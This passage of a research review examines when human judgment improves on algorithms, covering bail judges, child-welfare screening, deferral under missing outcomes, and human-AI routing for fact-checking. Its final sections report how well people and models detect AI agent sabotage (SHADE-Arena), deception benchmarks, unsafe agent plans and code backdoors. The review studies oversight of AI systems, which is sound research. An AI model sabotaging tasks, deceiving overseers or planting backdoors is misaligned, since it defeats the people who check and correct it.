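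| Model | Web search | Model alone | Best division with people | Share of statements left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 67.5% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 80.4% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 86.4% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

The contribution of people fell from about 3 points to well under 1. Most of that drop came from using a better model, even without web search. People had been useful largely because GPT-4o lacked knowledge that the next few versions had. Web search then raised the model's own accuracy by another 6 points and left people with almost nothing to add.

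Even the remaining 0.3 points may be an overestimate. No experiment tested people with the stronger model, so the calculation assumes that people who see a prediction of 50 percent are right 62 percent of the time, whichever model made it. That was plausible when people could search the web and the model could not. But if a strong model still predicts about 50 percent after a web search, the web probably doesn't settle the statement, and people would then do worse on it than V predicts.

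Some of the labels are also doubtful. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and judged the official answer wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. If that sample is typical, the model's true error rate with web search is between 5 and 6 percent, not nearly 14. They conclude that people keep "a respectable share of cases". That seems overstated, since many of those cases may have no clear answer.

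A model has access to what a clinician has noticed about a patient only if the clinician provides it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 language models on diagnosis with and without added clinical context. Context from an expert made all 21 more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first. Deliberately misleading context made 13 of them significantly less likely to do so, and GPT-4o had the largest drop in diagnostic performance, at 29.8 percent. Expert context also made the models' lists of possible diagnoses and next steps overlap more with the clinician's.

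So the models did use the context, but many of them did not distinguish good context from bad. A hospital that adds a field for blood thinners gives the model a fact, while a clinician who types in an impression of the patient gives it both private context and processing error.

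## Deployed systems in which people can override the algorithm

Courts and child-protection agencies have used risk scores for years while leaving the final decision to a person. When that person overrides the score, they may be using private context or making a mistake. The archives of these systems should be a good source of data on expert judgment, but many outcomes are missing because the decision itself determines which ones can be observed.

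### The missing outcomes

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have skipped court or committed a new offense if released. This is the selective labels problem, which the emergency-room study largely avoided. Private context makes this problem worse. If the judge detained one defendant and released others with the same features because of something missing from the file, the released defendants' behavior is a poor guide to what the detained one would have done.

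Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants with the same features, releases 800 and detains 200. Of the 800 released, 80 commit misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again. Either an informed judge or an arbitrary one could produce this record. The informed judge detains defendants who have threatened a witness, and 120 of the 200 would have committed misconduct if released. The arbitrary judge detains 200 people at random, and 20 of them would have committed misconduct, the same 10 percent rate as among those released.

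| | Informed judge | Arbitrary judge |
|---|---|---|
| Released defendants who commit misconduct | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Detained defendants who would have | 120 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Judge's accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy of releasing everyone | 80% | 90% |
| Judge's advantage | +4 points | −16 points |

A researcher who fills in the detained defendants' missing outcomes using those of released defendants will always conclude that the judge was arbitrary. If the judge was informed, the estimate is off by 20 points and has the wrong sign. Dropping the detained defendants doesn't help, because the judge and a rule of releasing everyone both release the other 800.

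The gap matters only when the algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant, because the outcome of release is then missing. When the algorithm recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the outcome can be checked. Without further assumptions, if a judge detains a share d of the defendants at some input, the judge's advantage over releasing all of them could be anything from −d to +d, a range that includes zero however many cases the court has.

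### Assigning judges by chance

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for factors such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and it recommends detention for about the riskiest 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

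The judges worked from a report that also contained information the algorithm ignores, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address, and a pretrial officer's notes about threats or mental illness. They generally decided before the hearing, which took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Most of the private context in this study was therefore in the report, and the city could have given much of it to the algorithm.

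Angelova and colleagues asked whether the judge or the algorithm would have had less misconduct while releasing the same share of defendants. This keeps a judge who is simply stricter than the algorithm from counting as less skilled. Plain accuracy would be an odd measure because the most accurate answer for almost everyone is "release". Few defendants commit misconduct, and the published averages imply a rate of only about 29 percent even among those whom judges released against the algorithm's advice.

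To find the algorithm's misconduct rate, they needed to know what every defendant below a given risk score would have done, including those whom judges detained. They used the fact that judges work rotating shifts, so that chance largely determines which judge sees a defendant arrested at a particular time and place:

1. Take all defendants below some risk score. For each judge, calculate the share released and the misconduct rate among them.
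2. Fit a line through the 62 judges and extend it to a release rate of 100 percent. A judge who released everyone would have no missing outcomes, and that judge's misconduct rate would hold for the other judges' defendants too, because all of them see similar people.
3. Repeat this for other risk scores to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate, and compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate.

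In the earlier example, if a colleague released a similar group of 1,000 defendants, the misconduct rate would be 20 percent in the informed judge's court and 10 percent in the arbitrary judge's. The line doesn't have to extend far in the real data, because many judges release nearly everyone.

### Nine judges in ten

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random. The misconduct rate was 15.9 percent among the defendants judges released, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everyone had been released. Since judges released 83 percent of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9 percent of the detained would have committed misconduct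 if released. That estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, but an informed judge would detain people with a much higher rate.

The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept both figures in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. The 10 percent estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or above 20 percent. The algorithm was a simple points system, and when the researchers replaced it with a machine-learning model that used the same inputs, the share of judges who did better fell to 5 percent.

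The differences between judges seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge predicted from the earlier cases to do one point worse than the algorithm did, on average, 0.69 points worse in the later ones. Luck alone would not produce that result. The result is weaker evidence that the best judges truly beat the algorithm, because judges could differ consistently even if they all did worse than it.

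### What the better judges did differently

To study the reasons, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups. They counted a judge as high-skill if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, a generous standard that could include judges who were probably worse. The published averages imply that the high-skill group handled about a fifth of all cases, twice the share expected of the best tenth of judges. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm for the high-skill group and 3.5 points higher for the low-skill group.

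The high-skill and low-skill judges used the recorded features in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, at the same risk scores and for similar defendants. The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the features alone. The two models' decisions had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly above the algorithm's. The high-skill judges had a lower misconduct rate than the model that imitated them, and the low-skill judges had a higher rate than theirs.

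So the difference between the groups doesn't come from how they read the features. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the high-skill judges made good use of private context. That may be right, but luck is another possible explanation. The researchers put judges in the high-skill group because their misconduct rates were low, so the group would tend to beat its imitation even if some of its members had only been lucky. The researchers also coded items from the judges' reports, such as a missing phone number or an officer's warning, but adding these to the imitation changed its misconduct rate for the high-skill group by only about 0.1 points. If private context explains the group's 1.5-point lead, most of that context must be something the researchers didn't code, even though they had the file the judges mostly worked from.

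Better judges may also have prevented misconduct instead of predicting it. At the same risk score, high-skill judges were 13 percentage points more likely to require supervision before trial and 9 points more likely to impose conditions about drugs and alcohol. Low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. Choosing the right condition takes knowledge of the defendant, so high-skill judges could still have been using private context. But their skill would then be in choosing conditions for defendants rather than classifying them, and a system that let judges choose only between release and detention would make no use of it.

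The evidence that private context misled the low-skill judges is more direct. They were more reluctant than the high-skill judges to release people without a phone number or with an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found that after low-skill judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The high-skill judges' rate didn't change. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, and less to race.

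### The case or the judge

A deferral rule can use good overrides only if it can predict from the features where they occur. In this study, high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm for the same sorts of defendants, so the features of an overridden case are little help in predicting whether the override was good. When Angelova and colleagues split the cases by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, they found that in every group of cases at least 74 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

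The judge's own record predicted good overrides, but most other facts about the judges were no help, including experience, gender, political party and whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, but the margin of error is wide.

This doesn't prove the features are useless. Angelova and colleagues didn't try to fit a deferral rule, and the better judges' advantage could have come mostly from a few kinds of defendant. Finding those defendants would be difficult with about 600 cases per judge and misconduct in only one case in seven.

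Still, the result suggests a limit of the formula for deferral. The expert's accuracy at an input, h(x), is an average over the judges who might take the case and over their private context. If most judges do worse than the algorithm and a few do better, h(x) can be below the algorithm's accuracy at every input, and the best rule that uses only the features then never defers. A rule that also chooses which judges to defer to could do better. Based on the averages above, requiring only the low-skill judges to follow the algorithm would reduce misconduct by 3.5 points in their cases and keep the 1.5-point gain in the other judges' cases.

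### Two earlier studies

Researchers used to draw opposite lessons from bail and child welfare. On bail, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, 2018) had already dealt with the problem that judges' own decisions generate the data. They also trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide instead of what defendants would do. From this, they concluded that a key problem was judges responding to "noise" as if it were signal. As with the imitations, the reasoning is that if judges depart from their usual pattern because they know something useful, they should do better than a model of that pattern.

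Angelova and colleagues confirmed this for most judges. Unrecorded information seems to have made those judges' decisions worse, but it may have improved the decisions of a few others. An average over all judges would hide this difference.

The child-welfare evidence comes from a technical fault at a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Since August 2016, an algorithm has scored most of these calls from 1 to 20, using the family's administrative records. Staff decide whether to investigate, but they need a supervisor's approval to ignore the highest scores. For a time, the fault gave the algorithm wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real events. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for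 Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been.

The staff's decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the displayed ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the others. Among the calls they investigated, the agency offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff were worse at disregarding scores that were too high, and a clear difference appeared only at the top of the scale. They still investigated 57 percent of the calls that the system wrongly flagged for mandatory investigation.

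This differs from beating a working algorithm. Much of what the staff knew came from correct records that they could look up and the algorithm should have had, so repairing the database query would remove that advantage. The staff may also have favored the correct score without noticing any fault, since anyone who listened to the call, read the file and gave the score only some weight would tend to agree with the correct score more than the wrong one. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no direct measure of harm to children, and the agency's decisions about services were selective labels, which existed only for families whom staff had investigated.

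*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomized trial with 4,681 children at another US child-protection agency, where teams of about five workers decide which reports to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could see a score based only on past child-welfare records. The agency deliberately left the current allegation out of the score, so the workers always had private context. Grimon and Mills improved on earlier outcome measures by using hospital records to measure harm, since these exist whether or not anyone investigated the family.

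Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent. The teams didn't investigate more families overall, or more of the children with high scores. They apparently chose better among children with the same score. Among children who scored 20 and whom the teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool and 0.1 above with it, although the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Teams with the tool also mentioned changes over time more often in their notes, which suggests that the score let them concentrate on what was new in the allegation.

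Whether the teams beat the algorithm alone is less certain, because the law didn't allow a trial in which decisions followed the score alone. Grimon and Mills instead calculated a best case for the algorithm, assuming that any child whom workers investigated but the algorithm would have skipped would have been no worse off without the visit. For realistic benefits of a visit, teams with the score still did slightly better than this best case, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that teams with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. This is reasonable because their assumption favors the algorithm, though the data are also compatible with a tie.

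The score helped most in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. A deferral rule couldn't use that uncertainty to choose cases, because the notes exist only after the team has discussed the case. The uncertainty also indicates where the score helped the workers, which may not be where the workers had relevant information that the score lacked.

The effects have been smaller in criminal courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far changed bail and sentencing decisions modestly at most. They cite a review of six pretrial instruments with AUROC values between 0.64 and 0.73, so the tools themselves are not strong predictors.

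### Learning where to defer from incomplete records

To train a deferral rule on its archive, a hospital or court has to make assumptions about the missing outcomes. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) work out what different assumptions can establish about the frontier of algorithms that can't become more accurate for one of two groups without losing accuracy for the other or treating the groups less equally.

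If Liu and colleagues assume nothing about why outcomes are missing, the data determine only a range of possible frontiers. The researchers can still sometimes show that an existing algorithm isn't on any of these frontiers. They can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This result holds when accuracy means the share of correct answers and fairness means making a given decision equally often in both groups.

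They need two assumptions to pin down the frontier exactly. Outcomes must be missing at random, meaning that among cases with the same features, whether an outcome is visible is unrelated to what the outcome is. Every kind of case must also have some chance of having a visible outcome. The first assumption holds for the arbitrary judge in the example but not for the informed judge, so anyone who assumes it when evaluating harsh overrides has ruled out useful private context in advance.

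A compromise is to limit how strongly the hidden information can affect decisions. The *marginal sensitivity model* does this with a number Γ ≥ 1. It assumes that the odds of a decision given the features alone differ by at most a factor of Γ from the odds given both the features and the outcome that would follow. In the example, the odds of detention given the features alone are 1 to 4. With Γ = 2, the odds must be between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2, both for defendants who would commit misconduct and for those who wouldn't.

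| Γ | Detained defendants who would have committed misconduct (of 200) | Judge's advantage over releasing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −16 points |
| 2 | 10 to 40 | −18 to −12 points |
| 5 | 4 to 100 | −19 to 0 points |
| 6 | 3 to 120 | −19 to +4 points |

The judge can be more accurate than a policy of releasing everyone only if Γ is above 5. The arbitrary judge, with a Γ of 1, and the informed judge, with a Γ of 6, have identical records, so the value of Γ has to come from another source, such as knowledge of how the court works or a comparison between judges who are randomly assigned cases.

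In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2023) build a deferral method on this model for choosing between treatments. In this setting, hidden information that affects both the choice and the result is called *hidden confounding*. In a version of their example, all patients have the same features. Half gain 2 points from treatment A and nothing from treatment B, and the other half gain nothing from A and 1 point from B. A doctor who has talked to the patients picks the better treatment 80 percent of the time.

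The doctor's patients gain 1.2 points on average, but would gain only 1.0 if everyone received A. Patients who received A in the past gained 1.6, because the doctor mostly gave it to those it would help. A method that ignores hidden confounding would therefore estimate a gain of 1.6 from giving everyone A, and would replace the doctor's decisions with that policy.

Gao and Yin's method calculates the algorithm's worst result compatible with the records and the chosen Γ. With the correct Γ of 4, the worst case for giving everyone A is 1.0, so the method leaves these patients to the doctor. It doesn't need a worst case for the doctor because the doctor's average result is in the records. If the hospital chose a Γ below about 2.7, the worst case would be above 1.2 and the method would still replace the doctor. If Γ is too high, the method leaves patients to doctors when the algorithm would do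 better.

In court, a judge's decisions take the place of the doctor's in this comparison, and they are harder to evaluate. The records show what released defendants did, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Before making the comparison, the court would have to assign the same fixed loss to every detention, whether or not the defendant was dangerous.

*B-Learner* (2023) uses a simpler rule. It estimates a range for a treatment's effect, assuming hidden confounding is limited, then recommends a treatment if the range excludes zero and defers to an expert otherwise. The rule doesn't account for how well the expert performs, so it has the same weakness as deferring whenever a model is uncertain.

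Another version of Gao and Yin's method gives each expert a separate Γ and sends each case to a particular person, which would suit the bail judges. In tests on loan and stroke data with three simulated experts, one of whom used much more hidden information than the others, this version did best when the Γ values were correct. When they were too high, the gains shrank but didn't disappear. The simulations were designed so that hidden information helped the experts. A further test used five real people's labels for scientific sentences, but Gao and Yin created the hidden confounding by deleting some of the cases.

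People who have seen a recommendation may not decide as they would alone. Better methods for missing outcomes would not solve this problem, which also affected the radiologists' readings. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, expect less blame for a release that the algorithm supported.

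## Studies in which the human has no private context

Bail judges and hotline staff had information that their algorithms never received. In many other experiments, the person and the model get the same picture or text. Human input can still improve results there, as it did in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment with distorted pictures. If it helps as much in these experiments as it does when people have private context, a gain from human input does not by itself show that the person had such context.

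### The experiments up to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone, and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

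| Experiments | Human and AI together, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Human alone better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI alone better than human alone | −0.54 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not significant) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler explanation is that the pair started from the person's own accuracy, since in over 95 percent of these systems a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. That input improved accuracy by 0.46 where the person was stronger and by 0.74 where the AI was stronger, but the second improvement wasn't large enough for the pair to match the AI's accuracy.

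The meta-analysis can't show that the +0.46 is the effect of private context, even though a person who knows more will often be the stronger party. Vaccaro and colleagues coded eleven characteristics of each experiment, including the type of task, the type of participant and whether the AI explained its answer, but not whether the person had information that the AI lacked.

A bird-classification task run by Cabrera and colleagues suggests that people and an AI can do better together than either does alone, even when the people have no private context. People alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people who saw the AI's prediction 90 percent. Some participants also read how accurate the AI was on that kind of image, but this gave them no information about the bird itself. When the same design was used with fake hotel reviews, people with the AI's prediction were right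 69 percent of the time, which was better than people alone (55 percent) but worse than the AI alone (73 percent).

These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the models date from before mid-2023 and the participants had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same experiments and found that participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session and were never told the right answers. The pooled effect was −0.31 where participants saw explanations from the AI but no right answers, and +0.30 where they saw both, though the second estimate rests on 24 effects and is compatible with zero. No experiment varied the feedback itself, so other differences between the experiments could explain the gap. If feedback does matter, an emergency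 doctor who seldom hears what happened to discharged patients would find it hard to learn when to overrule a model.

### Independent answers and a tie-breaker

People can also contribute without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

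With two classes, this amounts to a majority vote of two people and the AI that skips the third vote when the first two settle the matter. Suppose each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability q, and all three err independently. When the two people would give the same answer, that answer wins, and when they would differ, the AI's answer wins. The accuracy is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)q.

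This is higher than q as long as the AI's odds of being right are below the square of a person's odds. People who are right 75 percent of the time have odds of 3 to 1, so they can improve on any AI with odds below 9 to 1, which means accuracy below 90 percent. They can do this without private context as long as the errors fall on different cases.

Berger and colleagues tried the scheme on ten existing data sets, with over 41,000 human judgments on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos, news headlines and rearrest. It was more accurate than showing people the AI's answer as advice in all ten, by about 4.5 points overall. The difference arises when the first person and the AI disagree:

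| | Advised person ends up right | Tie-breaker is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong at first | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong, person right at first | 80% | 47% |

Advised people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not the AI was right. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend. They did worse when the AI was wrong, but the AI was right in 77 percent of cases, so the top row, which covers those cases, matters more. The bottom row also shows that human and AI errors are not independent, since people seeing a case for the first time did no better than chance when the AI had got it wrong.

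The scheme outperforms advised people, but where they had trailed the AI, it only narrowed the gap and so did not achieve complementarity. For hotel reviews, where people were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, the formula gives about 70 percent. The scheme also uses a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, and some of its lead over a single advised person may come from that extra opinion.

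In most of these tasks, the people and the AI judged much the same material. The hotel reviews are an exception, because the AI received the words in each review but not their order. Word order was therefore strictly private context, but people evidently gained almost nothing from it, since their accuracy was 51 percent.

Where private context does matter, a tie-breaker could do harm. If the patient has told the first doctor about taking blood thinners, a colleague who reads only the record may side with the model and outvote the first doctor. To prevent this, the first doctor would have to tell the colleague about the blood thinners as well as give an answer.

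Written medical cases give the human no private context, since there is no patient to question. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI systems made from more than 2,100 case descriptions. Groups that included both were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. The researchers attribute this to people and AI systems making systematically different errors.

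### Sending the uncertain cases to people

Developers train and check language models with human ratings, and increasingly with ratings from other models. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) divided the rating between humans and an AI according to the AI's confidence. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was accurate. The correct labels came from three trained fact-checkers per sentence.

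The AI rater was a version of Gemini that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, the researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several online participants.

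| Who rates | Accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without help | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people on the uncertain sentences | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| The same, with people who saw the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were worse than the AI overall but better on the sentences where it was uncertain, which produced a gain of 1.6 points. This figure slightly overstates the gain because Jain and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure it, although a range of other cut-offs also gave an improvement.

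They then tested nine kinds of help on new groups of participants. Unaided participants were right on 67.3 percent of the uncertain sentences. A list of the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised this to 73.3 percent, the only significant improvement. Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right but much worse than unaided participants when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

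The last row of the table probably overstates the benefit of the evidence, because those participants came later and many had practiced in earlier rounds. When Jain and colleagues later compared practiced people with and without the evidence, the combined accuracy was 90.5 percent with it and 90.3 percent without. Showing practiced people everything, including the AI's confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help.

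### Where confidence stopped working

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues) applies the same approach to nine question sets, with over 420 online participants and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The human figures are based on majority votes.

| Questions | People | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search (factual questions that need a search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
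| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mixed) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by AI agents) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All except SimpleQA | 49.9% | 68.9% |

The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent accuracy, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5 percent chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may be due to chance. Routing had little room to improve accuracy in any case, since people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 percent of questions.

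Routing failed most clearly on the three deception sets, which are also the closest to what a safety team would want people to check. The model's stated confidence there was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. Yet people and the model noticed different things. In Hidden Agenda, people caught social manipulation and the model caught technical threats. In SHADE-Arena, people recognized patterns familiar from everyday fraud. People had a capability advantage here, because they applied general knowledge to transcripts the model had also read. A confidence score that doesn't track the model's errors can't be used to find the inputs where people have that advantage.

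*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, had a better starting position but still found no dependable gain. It collected 3,957 questions on which people and models were about equally accurate. Majority votes of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3 percent of the time. Only the majority vote was right on 12.7 percent of the questions, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5 percent, so a perfect router between them would score 78.0 percent.

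As with the house prices, that figure includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, random guessing would on average correctly answer half of the questions the model got wrong. The people correctly answered 37 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong, although not all of these were yes-or-no.

Real routers fell far short of 78 percent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of human input. Even when they picked whichever routing rule did best on the test questions, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the human and the model alone. Some combinations produced gains, but no method did so consistently across tasks.

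Help from Sonnet made people less useful as a check on the model. Without help, they were right on 36.7 percent of the questions Sonnet got wrong. After seeing three candidate answers from Sonnet in random order, they were right on 20.6 percent of those questions. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got right rose by 7 points, so their overall score hardly changed. The researchers can't show that they assigned participants to the conditions at random, but the drop is large, and Jain and colleagues saw the same pattern when they displayed the AI's verdict with its reasoning.

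### Facts that anyone could look up

If people search the web while rating a sentence and find a page that the AI's search missed, that page is private context by the definition used so far. But it stops being private once someone runs a better search, whereas no search will find what a patient told a doctor an hour ago.

None of these studies shows how much it matters when people find outside information. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people who saw the AI's own quotations were more accurate than the AI on the uncertain sentences. They may have read the quotations more carefully, or they may have found other pages, which they were free to do. They also took longer, perhaps because they were opening the linked pages. An experiment that gave people the AI's evidence and blocked the web would separate the two explanations. Shi and colleagues don't know whether their participants searched,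 though the instructions for one set of questions, about unsafe plans by AI agents, forbade outside help. Unaided people still recognized 90 percent of the detailed unsafe plans in that set, so people can be good at this kind of checking using only the text.

In either case, routing by confidence mostly detects the model's shortfall, s(x) in the earlier decomposition, rather than a limit set by the features. Public facts settle whether phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae, so a model with low confidence on that question has failed to find those facts or has misread them. A better model can remove this shortfall without human help.

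The gains have shrunk, from 1.6 points for Jain and colleagues to 0.4 for Xu and colleagues and −0.3 for Shi and colleagues. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the tasks differ and the two later studies tested their rules on new questions. The fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky is a cleaner comparison because it kept the statements and the human data the same. It also found that people had less to add to a stronger model.

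Human skill can also improve. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study went from 75.1 to 82.7 percent accuracy on their own as they gained practice, but they were still 5 points below the AI.

Even the near-tie between people and Sonnet was partly a result of how the data sets were selected. Shi and colleagues kept only those on which a test model scored below 70 percent. They most often rejected a candidate because models already performed almost perfectly on it. On one rejected task, finding hidden backdoors in code, the test model was right 95.8 percent of the time.

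A second model can also supply some of the variety in errors that people bring. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. A perfect router between the two models would score 74.9 percent on the test questions, compared with 78 to 79 percent for a perfect router between a model and people.
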